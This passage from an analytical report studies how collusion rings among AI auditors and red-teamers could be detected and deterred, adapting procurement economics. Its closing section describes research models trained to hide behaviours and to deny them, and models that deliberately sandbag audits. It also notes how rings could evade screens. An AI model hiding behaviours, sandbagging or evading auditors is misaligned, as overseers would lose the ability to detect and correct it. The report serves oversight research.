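Tests that compare bids with costs would be harder still to apply. An AI auditor's costs depend on its staff, its other work and how well it already knows the developer's systems. A developer can't look up these costs, and a firm in a ring could misreport them. Auditors' quotes might also move together for innocent reasons, for example because the auditors all expect a developer's poor documentation to cause extra work. If they use the same AI model to prepare quotes, their prices could converge without any contact.

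Bid-based screens are therefore poorly suited to detecting collusion among auditors of the most advanced models. They could become useful for routine audits of ordinary AI products if buyers hold many similar tenders and share the records with a regulator. Until then, a screen that found no signs of collusion would be weak evidence that there was none.

In the Italian case, Consip asked for discounts on the daily rates of managers, senior consultants and junior consultants. AI developers could still ask auditors for daily rates, since these are easier to compare than the total prices of different audits.

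A regulator could then check whether any two auditors offered low rates to the same developer. If three auditors each offered low rates to two of six developers, chosen at random, the chance of no overlap would be only about 3%. Specialisation or conflicts of interest could explain a lack of overlap, so the regulator should ask about those before suspecting a ring.

These screens can't be used for bounties or shared pots, which have no bids. The organiser could calculate the coefficient of variation for validators' severity scores, but a low value would mean something different than it does for bids. Honest contractors' prices vary because their costs do, whereas honest validators are judging the same finding and ought to give similar scores.

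## Screens that use who reports what

Bounties and shared pots have no bids, but their organisers know who reported each finding, when they filed it and how they described it. Economists have built procurement screens that need only the bidders' identities, and these are easier to adapt than screens that rely on bid amounts. The evidence for them comes from public works contracts, and similar tests exist for peer review at computer-science conferences. Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a screen on AI red-teamers.

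### Firms that keep losing to the same rival

A firm that submits cover bids for another firm will repeatedly lose to it. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, look for this pattern using only lists of who bid and who won. For each pair of firms that met in at least three tenders, they count how often one of them won and calculate how likely that many wins would be if every bidder had an equal chance.

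Suppose firms A and B meet in three tenders and B wins all of them. With three bidders in each tender, the chance of this is 1 in 27, which is weak evidence when an investigator is testing thousands of pairs. With 15 bidders in each, it is 1 in 3,375.

Villamil and Kertész applied the test to 200,065 contracts that district offices of the Philippine public works department awarded from 2017 to 2025. After correcting for the number of tests, they flagged 8,728 of 245,368 possible loser–winner relationships. In 84% of these, the loser won none of the tenders that both firms entered. In one district, two firms both entered 171 tenders, and one won 164 of them while the other won none.

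A firm may also keep losing because its costs are higher, which the equal-chance assumption doesn't account for. Official cases provide a rough check. The ten offices named in referrals and criminal charges all had flagged relationships in 2023–2025, but so did three quarters of all offices.

A more useful figure is the share of contested tenders in which a flagged loser bid against its usual winner. It was 57%, 58% and 27% in the three offices referred for bid rigging, and averaged 26% in other offices with flags. Five of the remaining seven named offices were below that average, though their cases concerned kickbacks or conflicts of interest.

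### Groups that turn up together

Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, studied 276 roadworks auctions in Turin. Each contract went to the firm whose bid fell closest below an average that left out extreme bids, rather than to the lowest bidder. A cartel could move that average by submitting many bids, which a single firm could hardly do. In 2008 a court found that eight cartels, with 95 firms between them, had rigged these auctions, so the researchers could check their tests for collusion against known cartels.

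Their entry test counts how often a given number of suspects entered the same auction and compares this with groups of firms matched for distance from the site, capital and legal qualifications. All eight cartels showed unusual joint entry. As many as 16 members of one cartel entered the same auction, while at least 95% of the matched groups never had more than ten firms in one. Two of the cartels also had unusually few auctions that only two members entered, probably because two bids were too few to shift the average.

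A companion test, which requires bid data, caught six of the eight cartels. One of the two it missed had rarely rigged bids. The other had 19 firms, and the researchers tested the four that entered together most often. Those four were regular winners that bid normally, while the firms that supported them with extreme bids changed from auction to auction. An organiser who examines only the accounts that appear together most often could make the same mistake.

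### From bids to reports

Each of these patterns has a counterpart in an evaluation market, and each counterpart has an innocent explanation:

| Pattern in procurement | What an organiser could count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A firm keeps losing to the same rival | How often one account's reports duplicate another's earlier reports | One tester works faster |
| The same firms keep entering together | How often the same accounts report the same findings | They share a speciality or an AI tool |
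| Firms avoid each other's tenders | Whether two accounts share fewer findings than chance would produce | They have different specialities |
| Firms support the same winner | How often a validator approves one red-teamer's findings when other validators reject them | The validator knows the subject better |

Organisers should compare suspects with testers of similar skill and speciality, as Conley and Decarolis did with firms. Two experts on Portuguese jailbreaks will have more findings in common than two testers picked at random, even if they aren't colluding.

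Timing can add evidence, but it also needs a baseline. Suppose two accounts share ten findings in a two-week contest. If each files at random times, they have a 0.6% chance of filing any given finding within an hour of each other, so three such matches would be very unlikely by chance. But if both file everything on the last day, the chance rises to 8%, and three or more matches would happen about 4% of the time even without collusion.

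Similar wording is another clue. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* notes that some researchers describe a flaw in one sentence, while others write long explanations. Close matches in wording are therefore good evidence of copying when people write their own reports. They are weaker evidence if both testers had the same AI model write the report. A ring can also ask a model to disguise its copies.

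### How much overlap is too much?

Suppose a system has 200 flaws and two testers each find 20. If all flaws are equally easy to find, each flaw on one tester's list has a 10% chance of being on the other's, so the two share 2 on average. Only about one honest pair in a million would share 10 or more.

Now suppose that 20 of the flaws are easy to find and 180 are hard. Each tester finds, on average, half of the easy flaws and 10 of the hard ones. Two honest testers will then share, on average, 5 easy flaws (a quarter of the 20) and 0.6 hard ones (10 × 10/180), or about 5.6 in total. Roughly 1% of honest pairs would now share 10 or more. A contest with 50 such testers has 1,225 pairs, so about 12 pairs would look suspicious to an organiser who assumed that all flaws were equally easy to find.

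The organiser can estimate how easy a flaw is to find by counting how many accounts other than the suspects' reported it. Shared hard flaws are much stronger evidence of collusion than shared easy ones. If two testers each found 10 of the 180 hard flaws independently, the chance that they would share at least 5 is about 1 in 26,000.

The audit-contest formula rewards a ring for sharing only its common findings, and a ring that does this could still avoid the test. Its extra overlap would be among easy flaws, where honest testers also overlap most. The test should work better in contests like Gray Swan's, where even a copy of a unique break earned money.

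### How a ring distorts the safety estimate

Overlap also helps a buyer estimate how many flaws nobody has reported. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish are in the next catch. With two testers, the *capture–recapture* estimate of the total number of flaws is

(first tester's findings × second tester's findings) / shared findings.

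For two testers with 20 findings each and 2 in common, the estimate is 20 × 20/2 = 200, which is correct. The table shows what happens in other cases, though the system always has 200 flaws:

| What the testers did | Shared findings | Estimated total | Different flaws reported | Estimated flaws still unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked independently, all flaws equally easy | 2 | 200 | 38 | 162 |
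| Worked independently, 20 flaws easy | 5.6 | 72 | 34 | 38 |
| Shared some of their findings | 10 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Divided up the areas to search | 1 | 400 | 39 | 361 |

If the testers share findings, the buyer may think that only 10 flaws are left when there are 170. The ring gets paid for duplicates and makes the system look almost fully tested. If the testers instead divide up the search, the system looks less tested than it is, and the buyer might pay for more testing than planned.

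The estimate is unreliable even when everyone is honest. If all flaws are equally easy to find, two independent testers report at most one flaw in common about 38% of the time, so an estimate of 400 is poor evidence that they divided the work. Easy flaws and shared findings both lower the estimate, so buyers should be especially careful about treating a low estimate as a sign of safety.

### When testers use the same AI models

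Honest testers can also submit overlapping reports because they use the same AI models. Lang (2026), who works at the software company Red Hat, told an open-source security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the developers had made them public. In reply, greg k-h (2026) said that the Linux kernel's developers were receiving duplicates from different groups within a few days.

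ROI AI (2026) disagreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, saying it had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, which had not called any of them a duplicate. But this is weaker evidence than the experience of maintainers, who see reports from everyone.

Studies of other tasks also find that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

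Requiring testers to use models from different companies might therefore not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

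If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the rate is 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the rate only to 3.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured about the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. The rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the models' internal states, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

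Still, using the same model doesn't guarantee the same findings. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. A model could miss a flaw in one run and find it in another, and combining a model's three runs substantially improved coverage in most cases.

An organiser could use this variation to set a baseline by running the most popular models on the system several times and counting how many findings separate runs share. If two runs with 20 findings each typically share 9, two testers who share 10 have probably just used the same model.

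### Telling copying from coincidence

Teachers often detect copying from shared mistakes, because many students may know the right answer but few will make the same odd error. In bug reports, the shared mistake might be a wrong file name or an unnecessary step in the attack.

Matching mistakes are weaker evidence of copying when testers rely on AI. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Suppose copied mistakes always match, while the mistakes of people working independently match a third of the time. Five matching mistakes are then 243 times as likely if the testers copied than if they worked independently. If independent testers' mistakes match 87% of the time because they use AI, five matches are only about twice as likely if the testers copied.

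Records of how each tester searched would be better evidence. An honest tester usually makes failed attempts before finding an attack that works, while someone who copies a finding can use the working attack immediately. A careful ring could fake failed attempts, though this takes effort. An honest tester's record may also show no failed attempts if they prepared the attack on another system. Organisers could ask testers to keep their AI transcripts as well.

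Giving each tester a slightly different copy of the test system would help more. For example, each copy of an AI email assistant could have its own invented customers. If a report from one account names a customer who exists only in another tester's copy, the material must have passed between them. This would not prove that the testers agreed to share it, since one might have stolen the other's draft.

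### Rings among peer reviewers

Peer review at computer-science conferences resembles an evaluation market in which red-teamers also validate each other's findings. Many authors are also reviewers, and they "bid" on papers by saying which ones they want to review. Members of a collusion ring bid on each other's papers and then give them good reviews.

In August 2026, AAAI (2026), which runs a large AI conference, said it had received reports and supporting evidence of attempts to coordinate bids. It banned most assignments in which two authors would review each other's papers after bidding on them. It also planned to audit the reviews in any similar pairings that remained.

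Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether software could find such rings from bids and authorship alone. They added artificial rings to real bids from one conference and to a larger, partly synthetic set of bids. The detectors looked for groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often.

When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best detector's list had only a 31% overlap with the true ring, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. For example, a detector that flagged 11 people, including 5 of the 10 colluders, would score 5/16, or 31%.

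Many honest groups also had dense bids, often enough to hide a ring. But the detectors missed even some rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size. Undetected rings got a member assigned to as many as 30% of their papers. Large rings were easier to find, and some detectors reliably caught groups of 20 or more that bid on most of each other's papers.

The researchers assumed the original bids were honest, and their detectors ignored whether reviewers had relevant expertise. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the rings more realistic by giving members overlapping expertise. It simulated a conference with 140 AI agents as reviewers, 18 of them colluding. One detector found 16 of the 18 but flagged 89 reviewers in total, so only 18% of its flags were right. Picking reviewers at random would have been right 13% of the time.

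A stricter detector considered only the strongest bids. It flagged about four reviewers on average. About three of the 18 colluders were among them, and the other 15 went undetected.

Testing the effect of a group's verdicts may work better than looking for dense bidding. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove a suspected group's reviews and recalculate which papers the conference would accept. They also check whether the group's reviews lowered rivals' scores or caused unusual disagreement. They compare each result with those from random groups of the same size.

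They added artificial rings to data based on a conference with 2,594 submissions. Each of the three tests wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest groups, though using them together could raise that rate. Even together, the tests were reliable only for rings of about 20 or more. They might also flag honest specialists with similar tastes more often than they would a random group.

An organiser could apply the same method to validators. If removing five validators' verdicts would overturn the approval of 12 findings from their friends, but removing the verdicts of five random validators typically overturns one, the organiser should have someone else rejudge those 12. Most rings in evaluation markets will probably have far fewer than 20 members, though, so the organiser would need many verdicts from each member.

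### How many flags are right?

Even a fairly accurate screen will mostly flag honest people if collusion is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs of testers (2%) are colluding, and a screen flags 80% of the colluding pairs and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 160 colluding pairs and 490 honest pairs, so only about a quarter of the flagged pairs are colluding.

| Situation | Colluding pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
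|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| The screen flags only 1% of honest pairs | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| Shared AI tools raise this to 20% | 160 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Only 0.2% of pairs collude | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| A pair must also fail a second, independent screen | 128 | 25 | 84% |

Requiring a second screen helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. But an AI model that leads two honest testers to the same flaws may also make them use similar words, so overlap and wording screens could both flag them. A timing screen might be a better second check.

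Looking for groups of flagged pairs also helps. A ring of seven among 50 testers accounts for 21 of the 1,225 pairs, or 1.7%. The screen would flag about 17 of those 21 pairs and about 60 honest ones. If the false alarms are scattered at random, seven accounts with 17 flagged links among them will be easy to see. Seven honest users of the same AI model could form a similar cluster, so the organiser should check which tools the testers used before suspecting a ring.

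### What to do with a flag

Jecmen and colleagues recommend a thorough manual investigation before a conference acts against a suspected ring, because a false accusation can ruin an honest reviewer's reputation. An organiser should take the same care before withholding pay or banning anyone.

If two accounts overlap heavily, the organiser can count them as roughly one search when estimating how thoroughly testers have examined the system. It can do this without proving collusion, even if the overlap comes from a shared AI tool. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading AI models, acting as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

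Used this way, identity-based screens are well suited to bounties and shared pots, where organisers already hold the records and the same accounts repeatedly appear together. They should catch large or careless rings, but they will usually miss a pair of friends who share only common findings, and they can't detect suppression. They are much less useful for audits of the most advanced models, because few auditors examine the same version of the same system.

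## Auction formats and payment rules that weaken rings

A buyer who can't detect a ring may still be able to make it harder to sustain by changing how firms bid or how testers earn money. The evidence comes from procurement, laboratory experiments and one economic model of software bounties. Nobody appears to have tested these designs against rings in AI evaluation, so applying them there is partly guesswork.

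### Why the auction format matters

Suppose two firms could each do a job, one at a cost of 60 and the other at 80. Each knows the other's cost, and the buyer will pay at most 100. If they compete, the cheaper firm wins at a price of about 80, because it only has to bid just below its rival's cost.

In a *second-price auction*, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, or the buyer's maximum price if nobody else bids. Suppose that maximum is 100 and two firms form a ring. The firm with lower costs bids 60, and the other, whose costs are 80, stays out, so the buyer pays 100. The second firm gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because it would have to bid below 60 to win and would then receive only 60 for the work.

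In a *first-price sealed auction*, each firm submits one secret bid and the winner receives the amount it bid. The chosen winner now has to bid 100 to earn the ring's price, so the other firm can win with a bid of 99 and make a profit of 19.

| | Second-price auction | First-price sealed auction |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the firms compete | 80 | About 80 |
| Price if the ring holds | 100 | 100 |
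| Chosen winner's bid | 60 | 100 |
| Other firm's profit if it cheats and wins | −20 | 19 |

Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that rings are stable in open auctions, where bidders can see and answer each other's offers, but not in sealed first-price auctions. Graham and Marshall (1987) studied rings in open and second-price auctions, which are similarly vulnerable because in both, the ring's chosen winner can deter other members from competing by being ready to bid its own limit, and still get the ring's price if they hold back.

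Marshall and Marx (2006) found in *Bidder collusion* that a ring that can't control its members' bids can still end all rivalry among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. Some rings do control the bids, though. *Bidding Rings and the Design of Anti-Collusion Measures for Auctions and Procurements*, by Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, describes a contest for an American pipeline contract in which a competitor filled in its losing bid and gave it to the chosen winner to submit. Buyers should therefore collect each bid directly from the firm that made it.

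*Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren, 2019) tested Robinson's prediction on 144 students. Groups of three bid to buy an item, so a ring would lower the price instead of raising it. The instructions described a non-binding agreement that only the person who valued the item most would bid.

At least one other ring member bid anyway in 92% of the sealed auctions and 68% of the open ones. The seller's revenue averaged 98% of the second-highest value in the sealed auctions and 58% in the open ones. But the person who valued the item most won 78% of the sealed auctions, compared with 93% of the open ones. In procurement, this would mean giving more jobs to firms with higher costs.

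Other experiments have found no such advantage for sealed bids. In one that Hinloopen and colleagues cite, bidders could talk beforehand and pay each other afterwards, and very low prices were common in both formats. The students in Hinloopen and colleagues' own experiment could do neither. Sealed tenders also didn't stop the Ticino road builders, who rigged them for six years. Sealed bids therefore probably work best against rings whose members can't easily pay each other or meet again.

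A developer that asks several auditors for one final written quote each is already using the first-price sealed format. It loses the format's advantage against rings if it then calls the firms to ask whether they can beat the lowest quote, because the ring's chosen winner can then undercut a member who breaks the ring's agreement.

### Side payments, subcontracts and joint bids

If both firms in the example bid 100 and the buyer picks one at random, their combined profit averages 30. It would be 40 if the lower-cost firm always won, but that firm would have to share some of its profit with the other.

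*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) showed that a ring without side payments can do no better than submit identical bids. In the example, the cheaper firm would then earn 20 on average, the same as under competition, so it has little reason to join. Identical bids are also conspicuous, and the OECD (2025) advises buyers to investigate them and to set criteria for breaking ties. Firms that often meet in auctions can avoid the need for identical bids by rewarding one another with later contracts, as the Ticino ring did.

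A ring with side payments in effect holds its own auction among its members. Kovacic and colleagues describe American makers of cast-iron pipe who did this in the 1890s. The member that offered the others the largest bonus won the right to an order, and the other members invited to bid protected the winner by bidding slightly higher prices. The ring kept running accounts in which most bonuses cancelled out, so little money changed hands.

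Subcontracts can also disguise side payments. In Oklahoma, highway contractors agreed not to bid against a firm called Broce, which then gave one of them a subcontract. Kovacic and colleagues recommend avoiding subcontracts where possible. The OECD instead asks buyers to require that bidders disclose their subcontractors, joint contractors and relevant ties to other firms.

For AI audits, requiring bidders to disclose subcontracting works better than banning it. An auditor with good general staff may need another firm to test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and a ban would leave the buyer with a worse audit. The buyer could require each bidder to list its subcontractors and their fees in its quote, and bar the winner from later hiring a losing bidder without permission.

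Joint bids can reduce competition or increase it. If four capable auditors form two pairs, the buyer gets two quotes instead of four. But if two specialists couldn't do the work separately, bidding together adds a competitor. A buyer could therefore allow joint bids only when the partners explain why neither could do the job alone. This test would be too strict for bounties and contests, where almost anyone can work alone, but organisers could limit team size instead.

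### Ceilings on the price

Lowering the maximum price makes a ring less profitable. If the buyer in the example would pay at most 85, the ring could charge only 5 more than the competitive price, instead of 20. In *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, Chassang and Ortner (2018) interpret McAfee and McMillan's analysis as a case for lowering the maximum price.

But a lower ceiling does little to break up a ring that meets repeatedly, because it reduces the profit from cheating on the ring as well as the profit from colluding. It can also drive away honest firms. At a ceiling of 75, only the cheaper firm could afford to bid, and at 55 neither could.

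The buyer also needs to know what the work should cost. The official estimates in Ticino had come to reflect the ring's prices, and AI audits don't yet have a normal price. The OECD advises setting a reference price only after thorough market research, and keeping it secret from bidders. But secrecy may not be enough. Japan's infrastructure ministry kept its ceilings secret, yet winning bids in its price-only auctions averaged about 95% of the ceiling, perhaps because the firms could estimate costs the same way the ministry did.

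In a bounty, the posted reward already works as a ceiling, like the $20,000 top reward in Google's AI bounty.

### Why a minimum price can lower prices

A minimum price can weaken a ring by making its punishments milder. Suppose there is no minimum price and two firms each have costs of 80. In the ring, both bid 100 and the buyer picks one at random, so each earns 10 on average. A firm that cheats by bidding 99 earns 19 once, but if competition then drives the price down to 80, it earns nothing in later tenders. By the loyalty formula given earlier, the ring holds if the discount factor is at least 0.47.

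With a minimum price of 90, both firms bid 90 after the ring breaks up, and each earns 5 on average. Cheating now costs less in the long run, so the threshold rises to 0.64. If the ring breaks up as a result, the buyer pays 90 instead of 100. But if there was never a ring, the buyer pays 90 instead of 80.

Chassang and Ortner suggest setting the minimum bid at the bottom of the range of past winning bids. Honest firms would seldom bid lower, so the rule would cost little if there is no ring. In their model, ring members can punish a cheat by bidding aggressively low, so even a low minimum can limit the punishment.

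They tested this on 10,533 public works auctions in 14 Japanese cities from 2007 to 2016. Six of the cities introduced minimum prices in that period, and the researchers compared each with two similar cities. Among winning bids above 80% of the ceiling, the average fell by about 2 percentage points. Without collusion, a low minimum should not reduce high bids, so the fall is also evidence of rings. The fall was significantly larger when the winner was a frequent bidder, as the theory predicts for ring members.

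Winning bids overall fell by about 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A minimum price raises the lowest bids and lowers the highest, so a city that sets one too high could pay more. These results are good evidence that minimum prices can disrupt rings, but weaker evidence that they save money.

The cities had introduced minimum prices to prevent bids so low that the work would suffer, as it probably did in Gujarat's underpriced audits. But a minimum fee for AI audits would not make a well-paid auditor careful, and it would exclude METR, which takes no money from AI companies, unless the rule exempted evaluators that work for free.

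### Choosing auditors by quality

Choosing the cheapest auditor may result in a shallower audit. An auditor can cut its price by running fewer tests or assigning junior staff, and the developer may not notice. The OECD recommends selecting on price mainly when quality is easy to define.

Scoring bids on quality as well as price can also disrupt rings. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) studies Japan's infrastructure ministry, which began replacing price-only auctions in 2005. In the new auctions, the firm with the highest ratio of quality grade to price won. The ministry published each firm's bid and grade but not its proposal.

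Suppose bids are scored by dividing grade by price. A ring's chosen winner bids 95 and gets a grade of 110, for a score of 1.158. Another member bids 98, as agreed, but gets a grade of 114 and wins with 1.163. The others can't tell whether that member secretly improved its proposal or the graders happened to like it. Punishing the member may start a price war when no one cheated, but if the ring never punishes such wins, members can cheat without consequences.

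Winning bids averaged 94.7% of the ceiling in the price-only auctions and 89.5% in the scored ones. These are raw averages, and the scored contracts were larger. The ministry was also opening its tenders to more firms at about the same time. But most large contracts were already open to all qualified bidders, and there the gap was wider (96% versus 88%).

Better work costs more, so honest firms would be expected to charge more under scoring. Prices fell instead, which suggests that rings had been keeping bids high. Prices also fell in the price-only auctions that continued after the change. Ortner and colleagues take this as a sign that future collusion had become less valuable, so members had less to lose by cheating on the ring.

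Scoring makes price screens less useful, because a firm may win with a high bid. It also lets graders favour a friend. The ministry used a committee of engineers and kept their names secret while they served.

This risk is greater in an AI audit if the developer grades the proposals, because it could give the best grade to the auditor it expects to be most lenient. A regulator or an independent panel could grade them instead, while the developer pays. Proposals are only promises, so someone would still have to check later that the auditor ran the tests it had proposed.

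### Hiding bids and varying the contracts

Members of a ring need to check whether everyone kept the agreement, and a buyer who publishes every losing bid helps them do it. If the buyer publishes only the winner's name, members can still see who won the contract, but not whether the others submitted the agreed cover bids.

The OECD advises buyers to conceal bidders' names and number during the tender, answer questions anonymously, and avoid bringing bidders together for a site visit. However, keeping bids secret makes it harder for outsiders to detect corruption. A developer could publish the winning auditor's name and send all the quotes to a regulator, who could check the choice and run price screens.

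Hiding bidders' names won't achieve much when only three firms can do the job and their staff already know each other. The winner's name has to be made public anyway, because readers of the audit need it to judge whether the auditor is independent.

Larger, less frequent contracts make cheating on the ring more tempting. In the example with two equal firms and no minimum price, the ring holds if the discount factor is at least 0.47. Suppose the ring has a 10% chance each month of ending for some outside reason. With monthly contracts, the discount factor is 0.9 and the ring holds. If the buyer combines a year's work into one contract, the factor falls to about 0.28 (0.9^12), and each firm would do better by breaking the ring to win the whole contract.

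The OECD also recommends varying the size and timing of contracts, so that firms can't divide them evenly. When few bidders are likely, it advises against splitting the work into as many lots as there are bidders, or a multiple of that number. If a developer tenders four audits of similar value and only four firms can do them, each firm can easily take one.

Combining audits into one very large contract, however, may exclude small specialist evaluators, and an auditor that depends on one developer for a year's income has more reason to please it. Illinois requires annual audits, which makes the work predictable, but developers could still vary the tender date and the areas auditors must focus on.

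For tendered audits, the best choice is probably a single round of sealed quotes, with an independent panel grading quality. Some evidence supports each part, and neither requires the buyer to know the right price. They will work much better for routine audits, where new firms can enter, than for audits of the most advanced models. When only a handful of firms could do the work, a regulator may do better to remove bidding altogether and assign auditors at random for a fixed fee, as in Gujarat.

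### What bounties and contests can borrow

Auction formats that work through prices have no counterpart when the organiser posts the reward, because testers don't bid. Rules about information and timing carry over more easily:

| Procurement design | Counterpart in a bounty or contest | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | Reports stay secret until the contest closes | Testers can't learn from one another |
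| Hidden losing bids | Duplicate counts and detailed results appear late | Testers can't promptly check the organiser's decisions |
| Irregular contracts | Rounds vary in date and subject | Good testers may be busy |
| Minimum price | A minimum payment for valid work | It attracts false accounts |
| Second-price auction or price ceiling | None if the organiser posts the reward | Not applicable |

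Sealing reports prevents ring members from using the organiser's records to check on each other, though they can still share reports privately. Suppose two members agree that only one of them will report each rare finding and that they will split the reward. If the organiser never publishes who reported what, the member who was paid could tell the other that the report had failed. Delaying the duplicate count also prevents the information leak that live judging causes.

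A standing bounty never closes, so its organiser could release verdicts in monthly batches. The developer should still start fixing dangerous faults immediately, even if an early fix reveals that someone reported them.

The organiser should vary the dates of rounds and the systems under test. This makes it harder for a ring to plan who will report what, and its members can't be sure when they will next have a chance to return a favour. Rewards should stay steady so that testers have no reason to wait for a better-paid round.

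As a counterpart to a minimum price, an organiser could guarantee a minimum income for honest work. A ring is easier to sustain when honest work pays badly, because an expelled member then loses more by returning to it. In the earlier table of invented figures, increasing honest pay from 10 to 20 raised the loyalty threshold from 0.43 to 0.60. The organiser could do this by topping up the income of anyone who submits valid work but earns less than 20.

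A flat payment to every participant wouldn't change the threshold, because it would add the same amount to a tester's income inside the ring, outside it and after a betrayal. A top-up goes only to testers whose income is low, but it makes extra accounts profitable, so the organiser would have to check identities first.

### When punishing duplicates backfires

Fining testers for duplicate reports to discourage copying can leave the organiser worse off. Zhou and Hui (2026) reach this conclusion in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, which models bug bounties as *coopetition*, a mixture of cooperation and competition.

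In the model, a firm and a group of hackers search for the same flaw. A hacker who finds it first either reports it for the bounty or exploits it, whichever pays more. The firm wants the hackers' help but also searches itself, because finding the flaw first saves the bounty and prevents an attack. The more effort someone puts in, the more likely they are to be first.

Hackers also submit duplicate and worthless reports, which the model treats alike. The more hackers search, the more of these reports they produce, and the firm has to take time from its own search to deal with them. Zhou and Hui compare two responses. The firm can penalise such reports, for example by lowering the sender's reputation score, as the bounty platform HackerOne does for duplicates, or it can get better at sorting them, perhaps with software.

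A penalty makes hackers spend more time checking their reports and less time searching. This lowers the firm's payoff if the firm is much less efficient than the hackers at finding flaws and unwanted reports are either rare or easy to process. Otherwise, the penalty helps. Better sorting helps whenever it doesn't cost too much, because it frees the firm's staff without slowing the hackers.

A penalty for duplicates can take up more time than it saves. Suppose 100 testers search for ten hours each and together submit 50 duplicates, which take staff half an hour each to process. If the penalty makes every tester spend two of their ten hours on checking, the organiser loses 200 hours of searching to save at most 25 hours of staff time. If each duplicate took eight hours to process, the penalty could save up to 400 hours and might be worthwhile.

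The first case may be common in AI red-teaming, where organisers hire outsiders to find faults that the developer's staff miss. But deciding whether two jailbreaks are duplicates can take much longer than half an hour. Zhou and Hui cite software that identified duplicate bug reports with up to 98% accuracy, although ordinary bugs are easier to match than jailbreaks.

A fine can also discourage testers from reporting obvious faults. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 to the first reporter and fines each later reporter $200. A tester who thinks there is an 85% chance that someone has already reported a fault expects to lose $20 by filing. Without the fine, the tester would expect to gain $150. If every tester reasons this way, a fault that many people have found may go unreported. The organiser would also lose the independent duplicate reports that confirm faults and help to estimate how many remain.

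Zhou and Hui's model has no rings, so it leaves out the benefit of deterring them. A fine for overlap makes deliberate copying more expensive, and in a contest with many false accounts, this could outweigh the reduction in searching. But the fine depends on the overlap, not its cause, so it affects honest testers just as much.

Fining testers for duplicate reports also punishes bad luck if the organiser hides reports until the contest closes, because honest testers cannot check whether theirs are duplicates. An organiser who hides reports should instead pay little or nothing for duplicates and penalise testers only when there is evidence of copying, such as a report that names an invented customer who appears only in another tester's copy of the system.

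## Planted flaws, blind re-tests and rewards for informers

Screens and payment rules do little against suppression, because a missing finding leaves no record. But an organiser of AI evaluations, unlike a road-building agency, can put a known fault into the system before testing starts and see whether testers report it. Researchers have built many such *planted flaws* to measure how well honest auditors search, but nobody appears to have used them to catch colluding testers. The evidence on informers comes from cartel enforcement and laboratory experiments.

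### How researchers plant a flaw

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations when users ask for sources on AI safety.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way, and these models began to act as described. Many models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to admit it, using a weaker and a stronger method.

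A planted flaw doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An organiser should run a similar check before giving a model to testers, because a tester can't suppress a finding if the planted flaw doesn't work.

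### How often honest teams find them

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found a model's hidden goal in a 2025 exercise by Marks and co-authors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded much less often. A different agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious conversations it produced.

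Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. One group prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones, some with distracting habits such as switching languages. A second group spent 160 person-hours examining them and classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and cleared one of the sandbagging models. With 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

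| What the searchers looked for | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden goal | Four human teams | Three found it |
| The same hidden goal | AI agent, single runs | Found in 13% of attempts |
| The same hidden goal | AI agent, many runs pooled | Found in 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours | AI red-teaming agent | Found seven |
| AuditBench behaviours, easiest models | AI agent with various tools | Found in 51% of attempts |
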